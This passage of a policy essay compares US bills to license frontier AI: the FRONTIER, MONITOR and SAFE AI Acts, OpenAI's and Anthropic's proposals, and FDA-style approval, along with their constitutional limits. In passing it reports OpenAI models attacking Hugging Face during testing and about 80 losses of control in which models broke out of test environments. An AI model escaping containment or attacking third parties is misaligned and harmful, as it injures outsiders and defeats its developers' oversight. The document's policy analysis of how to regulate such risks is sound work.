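A developer that knows the government's criteria can test its model against them before release, and if it is given the reasons for a decision, it can correct a mistake or challenge a bad decision. Without criteria or reasons, its best protection is to stay on good terms with officials. Their absence could also directly reduce safety. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order might discourage companies from being open with the government about their models, since officials could use a disclosed weakness as grounds for a shutdown.

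The public also needs published criteria to judge whether the government has failed to use its veto when it should have. Without them, if the administration lets a dangerous model through, nobody outside can show that the model met the conditions for a suspension. OpenAI submitted Astra for review and Altman called the process "productive", but he represents the company under review, and the government has published no result that would let others check his account. The same secrecy would hide favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names one political party a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other. There is no sign that this has happened, though the present rules might keep it hidden.

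If the government published everything, developers could tune a model to pass a known test. The government could avoid most of this problem by keeping the test questions classified while publishing the capabilities that trigger a review, what a developer has to demonstrate, how long officials have to decide, and a short statement of reasons for each restriction or clearance. The published material would probably need no more than seven pages.

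## Proposals for licensing by statute

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would write the government's power to block a model into statute. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which sent the June letters, and none would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). They differ mainly in when the government gets involved. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models against federal standards. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standard and would reserve the power to block a model for emergencies.

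### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released for discussion in June. The draft would have licensed private "independent verification organisations" to judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate to the risk, whereas Illinois's auditors mostly check whether a company followed its own rules. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that the verifiers could not have forced a company to follow their advice. The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so much state law.

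The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft covered only companies with more than $50 million in revenue. A well-funded laboratory with no products to sell could therefore have trained a frontier model without owing any duties under the draft. Obernolte and Trahan closed this gap when they introduced the frontier-safety part as a separate bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

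The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers of duties in the July bill. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report at release and report critical safety incidents. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years must also publish and follow a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must retain a licensed verifier, which can see unredacted records at any time.

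Loss of control over a model counts as a reportable incident under this bill even if nobody is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, by Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, takes this to mean that developers must report any model that breaks out of its test environment within 72 hours. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the roughly 80 losses of control that it later acknowledged to California. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and Parshall wants Congress to clarify what it covers.

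Under the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), developers would still write their own frameworks, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for them. Verifiers would apply a separate test, which accepts a model's safeguards if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. A developer that expected its model to cure diseases could use this test to justify a considerable chance of disaster. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against harms, but the patient who risks the side effects is the one the drug might cure. A catastrophe caused by AI could kill people who never used the model.

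To get a licence, a verifier must show that it is independent of the industry and submit the benchmarks and methods it will use. The regulator must revoke the licence if models the verifier has assessed turn out to fail the test, unless the verifier found the fault and the developer ignored adequate advice on fixing it. The scheme resembles the regulatory market that Hadfield and Clark proposed. Both depend on officials noticing when a verifier is too lenient.

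The bill's strongest provision lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination, and it expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can extend it only with a new finding. Each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer can request an expedited hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order. After that, the developer can go to the federal courts in Washington. The maximum penalty for defying an order is $10 million per violation per day, more than a third of daily revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue. Wilful defiance is also a crime.

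These rules would have improved on the June letters by requiring Lutnick to give reasons and to find an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. A bypass that several weaker models could match would probably not have met that standard. But the controls on Fable lasted only 18 days, so a provisional order could do as much commercial damage before any final finding. The bill also makes this power the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who cited some other ground, such as foreign intelligence, might still be able to use export controls.

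Parshall identifies several gaps in the bill. The regulator has no power to demand documents, so it learns only what developers and verifiers report. The Secretary does not have to act on a verifier's warning. The bill drops the June draft's whistleblower protections and appropriates no money, whereas that draft gave CAISI $100 million a year. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that a single line in the definitions establishes the Under Secretary's post. The regulator can also raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so it could not regulate a small model that turned out to be dangerous.

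Trahan has since revised the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would displace only weaker state laws, widen incident reporting, and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Neither they nor Hashim and colleagues mention a change to the hearing or the time limits. Obernolte has not signed on to the new version, so the bill has lost its Republican sponsor for now.

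### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. According to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he had argued in October that voluntary commitments would fail because there was "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem". The bill would have independent verifiers test models, as the FRONTIER Act would, but the developer would have to wait for approval before releasing them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

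In a licensing system the government can block a model by doing nothing, so deadlines and appeals matter more than in an emergency system, where officials have to act. Hashim and colleagues mention neither a deadline nor an appeal for the MONITOR Act. If the bill lacks a deadline, an official could hold up a model for months without giving a reason. The requirement also applies to release, so a developer could still be free to use an unapproved model for its own research.

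Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also cap how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, limit the resources that go into them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

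The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could have relied on such a rule without proving that OpenAI's testing was careless, though much would depend on how Congress defined an unintended action.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from Sara Jacobs's office, promises civil penalties, "targeted emergency authority" and due process, but does not explain how a company would appeal. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, and most other provisions after 18 months. That is a long wait because the best models change every few months, but an agency could hardly write standards and hire evaluators for several companies much faster.

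| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Size of the developer for verification, imminent catastrophic risk for an order | A planned release | Planned release or internal use |
| Who sets the standard | Developer, above a federal minimum for frameworks | Commerce regulator, through its evaluation rules | Government |
| Who gets the evidence | Licensed private verifier | Private verifier | Government evaluators inside the company |
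| Who decides on release | Developer, unless the Secretary of Commerce intervenes | Government | Developer, if the model meets the standards and the Secretary does not block it |
| Time limits | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one | None reported | Most duties start after 18 months |
| Appeal | Hearing, then federal court | None reported | Due process promised, details not announced |
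| Power to block | Suspend development, release or internal use | Refuse approval | Block release, or halt a model in an emergency |

Other members of Congress have proposed stricter versions. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to have their systems tested by the Department of Energy before release and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed licensing companies as well as their riskiest products. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewable every ten years. Elected politicians would then make the decision, and a rich company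 can lobby them more easily than it can change a test result.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress convenes in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Any bill that passes will need his signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

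### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

AI companies have their own plans for a federal law. OpenAI publicly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In June 2026 it published a blueprint that combines a federal gate for frontier releases, relying on CAISI, with private assessors and liability for severe harm. Companies that follow the rules would get no blanket exemption from liability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines the blueprint critically.

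The bills share much of OpenAI's proposal but differ from it in how much they specify. All three rely on a federal office in the Commerce Department, the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts use private assessors, and the SAFE AI Act has a liability rule. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that OpenAI states liability only as a principle, even though the other duties depend on it to be effective. It adds that the gate constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has enough staff to keep up with every release. A company that proposed an unfunded gate could look cooperative while risking little, although OpenAI does not control the agency's budget.

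Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October that would limit the government more tightly. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and no other official could suspend one. The judge could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, and the risk would have to be on the scale that the FRONTIER Act calls catastrophic. The draft would also override some state laws.

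Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Bullock, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, is milder. He agrees that the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act but observes that a hostile president could most easily abuse emergency shutdowns and broad rule-making. Anthropic had good reason to worry about that after June. Requiring a court order is a reasonable answer, since judges can act within hours when they have to. Barring every other official from acting is harder to justify, because it would leave the public dependent on one department's willingness to go to court.

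### Drug approval as a model

Advocates of licensing often point to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They use "approval regulation" to mean a system in which a company must run experiments and the government grants or refuses a licence based at least partly on the results.

A company that wants to sell a new drug must prove that the drug is safe and effective. It must first submit its plan for testing the drug on people, and the FDA has 30 days to stop the trial before it begins. Testing then usually proceeds in three phases, from a few volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients. Before the last phase, the company can ask the agency to agree in writing on the trial's design, including how many patients it will enrol and which outcome will count as success. Once they agree, the company can't redefine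 success to suit the results, and the agency can back out only if an important scientific problem emerges.

A similar agreement would have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. If a regulator had agreed on a test of long-range autonomy beforehand, OpenAI would have had to use that test to show that the model lacked such autonomy, or add the safeguards.

A company cannot sell a drug without FDA approval, and every month of delay costs it sales under a patent that will expire. Companies therefore tend to run the trials the FDA asks for, even when the request is informal. The FAA had the same power to withhold approval from Boeing but still approved the 737 MAX.

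Carpenter and Ezell think a simple copy of drug approval would fit frontier AI badly, and one of their four reasons is that the product is hard to define. A pill in a pharmacy has the same ingredients as the pill in the trial, but developers update their models, and customers connect them to tools that change what the models can do. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by requiring a new assessment after a substantial modification, such as publishing the weights, and lets the regulator decide what else counts.

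The harms from AI are also harder to estimate than those from drugs. A trial with thousands of patients can estimate how often a drug damages the liver, but nobody can run a comparable trial of whether a model will help someone start a pandemic. Experts may not agree on what the possible outcomes are, let alone how likely each one is. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. The risks can also spread from users to people who never chose to take them. Several parties share responsibility for how a model behaves, including the developer, the cloud company that hosts it and the firms that build products on it, so a licence for one of them may not control the others.

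Carpenter and Ezell still see possible roles for approval in parts of frontier development and in other high-risk uses of AI. They expect regulators to use what they learn from one kind of rule to improve the next.

AI models can also cause harm earlier than drugs. An untested drug in a laboratory freezer harms nobody, but OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while they were still being tested. The closest equivalent in drug law is therefore the 30-day review before human trials, not the final decision on sale. An AI regulator could likewise approve the conditions of a dangerous test in advance, including isolation of the test environment and monitoring.

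None of the three bills copies the drug system exactly. The MONITOR Act comes closest on the burden of proof, because a developer cannot release without approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must justify an order, but the regulator approves the verifiers' methods in advance, much as the FDA agrees on a trial design. The SAFE AI Act would go further than drug law by having CAISI do the testing itself, whereas the FDA mostly reviews trials that companies run and pay for.

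### The practical objections

Licensing may protect companies that already have licences. Drug regulation provides some evidence. The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas estimated in 1990 that FDA rules had sharply cut the research productivity of small drug companies, while the largest companies gained more in sales from the reduced competition than they lost. This fits Stigler's theory of regulation. A frontier developer that had spent years learning to satisfy CAISI would have the same advantage over a newcomer.

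The usual way to limit the burden on smaller companies is to exempt them, and the FRONTIER Act's tiers do this well. Only the largest developers, roughly five companies by Parshall's count, would need a verifier, and a company that can spend $10 billion on AI can afford one. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of favourable comments from Lori Trahan's office, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised the July bill for leaving the rest of the industry alone. The drawback is that a small company with a dangerous model gets less scrutiny. Congress could reduce this problem by letting the regulator bring in a smaller developer whose model matched the licensed ones on tests of dangerous capabilities.

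Staffing is the more serious problem. A regulator with too few experts will either delay every model or approve whatever it receives, and the industry can pay those experts far more. The July bill gives the new office eight or nine major tasks in its first six months and no money for them. Since 1992 the FDA has charged drug companies fees, which now pay for most of its drug reviews, and AI companies could easily afford similar fees. But the drug companies bargained for review deadlines in return. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials disputed some of their data, but the finding is a reason to let a regulator pause the deadline when evidence is missing.

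The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are only about five laboratories, government testing could be quicker and more independent than creating a market of private assessors. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes such a market, argues that competing verifiers would adapt faster than fixed rules. Both could be right, since private verifiers could examine a company's management continuously while a small government team tested only the most dangerous capabilities.

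Officials might also use a licence to punish a company they dislike. This objection has been stronger since June 2026, when the administration restricted a company it was already publicly fighting. Congress cannot easily solve the problem by creating an independent agency, because, as Parshall notes, the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would have no Senate confirmation or fixed term. Congress can still require procedures that make a grudge harder to hide, such as a written finding, a burden of proof on the government, and an order that expires. Under a licensing system, a short deadline after which the developer can go to court would have a similar effect.

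Open-weight and foreign developers are harder to regulate. The July bill applies to any entity operating in American commerce, so it would cover a Chinese company that sold its services in the United States. It would do little about a company with no American staff or assets that published its weights. If American companies waited for approval and such a company did not, users could switch to its models. This is a reason to avoid long delays for capabilities that foreign models already have, and a regulator should compare each model with what people can already download. The same reason doesn't apply to a capability that no foreign model has, where a delay gives defenders time to prepare. If an American company publishes its weights, review has to come before release to have any effect.

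### Constitutional limits

The First Amendment makes prior approval of speech very difficult to defend, and courts have sometimes treated software as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. A developer could argue that publishing weights, or letting a model answer questions, deserves the same protection, but courts have not settled this. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

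If the argument succeeded, the details of the bills would be decisive. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's film licensing system for lacking safeguards, and held that a censor must bear the burden of proof, decide within a short fixed period, and get a prompt ruling from a judge. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have most of these features, though the developer has to ask for the hearing. A drug-style licence does not, because it puts the burden of proof on the applicant.

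The MONITOR Act would therefore be the most exposed of the three to a First Amendment challenge, but it would probably not have to meet the film standard. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a permit system that applies regardless of what people say needs only clear criteria and effective review by a court. A rule that blocks a model because it can break into hospital networks regulates what the software does, while a rule that blocked it for its political answers would regulate speech. If the criteria were vague, a regulator could start blocking models for their answers without saying so. Published technical criteria would protect companies from this and make the law easier to defend in court.

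Due process is less of an obstacle. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let the city seize and destroy poultry that inspectors considered rotten before its owner had a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. By the same reasoning, the government could suspend a dangerous model before holding a hearing, as long as the hearing followed quickly. A 45-day wait may be too long for a company whose main product is off the market.

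Giving government evaluators permanent access to a company may violate the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. Bullock sees this problem in the auditor access that Anthropic's draft provides. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a business must normally have a chance to contest a demand for its records before it faces a penalty for refusing, with an exception for a few closely regulated industries such as mining and firearms. Congress could argue that frontier AI belongs among them. A safer statute would give the company a quick way to object to a particular request while evaluators kept the access they already had.

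Companies might also challenge the disclosure duties as compelled speech. Parshall warned in July that if a court struck down those duties but left the ban on state laws in place, neither the federal government nor the states could require disclosure. The revised bill reduces that risk because it overrides only weaker state laws, and a sentence ending the ban if the duties are struck down would remove most of the remaining risk.

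### Safeguards against capture

A company gains more from a licence than it loses from a disclosure duty, so a licensing agency will attract more lobbying. Congress can make capture harder by having someone other than the developer set the standard, as the SAFE AI Act would do, and by having it drafted in public. The July FRONTIER text requires the regulator to publish its proposed rules and take public comments. Everyone would see the same draft and comments, unlike in the EU code's separate workshops. Companies would still supply most of the technical comments, but a rival or a university laboratory could answer them on the record.

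Direct testing by the government reduces a developer's control over the evidence. The Hawley–Blumenthal proposal to demand the weights would give officials the most freedom, because they could run tests the company had not thought of or did not want. It would also create another place from which a foreign state could steal the weights. Testing on the company's premises, as the SAFE AI Act envisages, would avoid most of that risk. It would still limit the developer's control if the evaluators chose the tests and could check that they had the same model the company's own staff use.

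A regulator should publish its reasons for approvals as well as refusals. A company that is refused will usually complain, but nobody inside the process has a motive to expose a lenient approval. The FDA publishes its reviewers' reports on the new drugs it approves, so outside scientists can see where the reviewers disagreed. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive each emergency order and a report every six months on the use of the power, but these would not reveal warnings that the Secretary decided not to act on.

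Evaluators who work in a company's offices for years may come to share its view of the risks, and may hope for a job there. Federal law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the government. A similar rule would suit the SAFE AI Act's evaluators, as would regular rotation between companies. A much longer ban could do more harm than good, because the few people who can do this work would be reluctant to take a government job that shut them out of their field. The July bill has conflict-of-interest rules for private verifiers and provides for an annual report from Congress's auditors on the verifiers' independence. The summary from Trahan's office mentions no such rules for the officials who license the verifiers.

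The FRONTIER Act is weakest on outside challenge, because the developer can contest an order but nobody can contest the lack of one. Drug law gives outsiders a little more, since anyone can petition the FDA to withdraw a drug and expect an answer. But when doctors opposed to abortion sued over the abortion pill mifepristone, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2024 that they had no standing, because the approval had not injured them. Most critics of an approved AI model would have the same problem. State attorneys general would be better placed to sue. The July bill already lets those who opt in sue over breaches of the reporting and verification duties, and Congress could add a right to a written answer when the Secretary declines to act on a verifier's warning.
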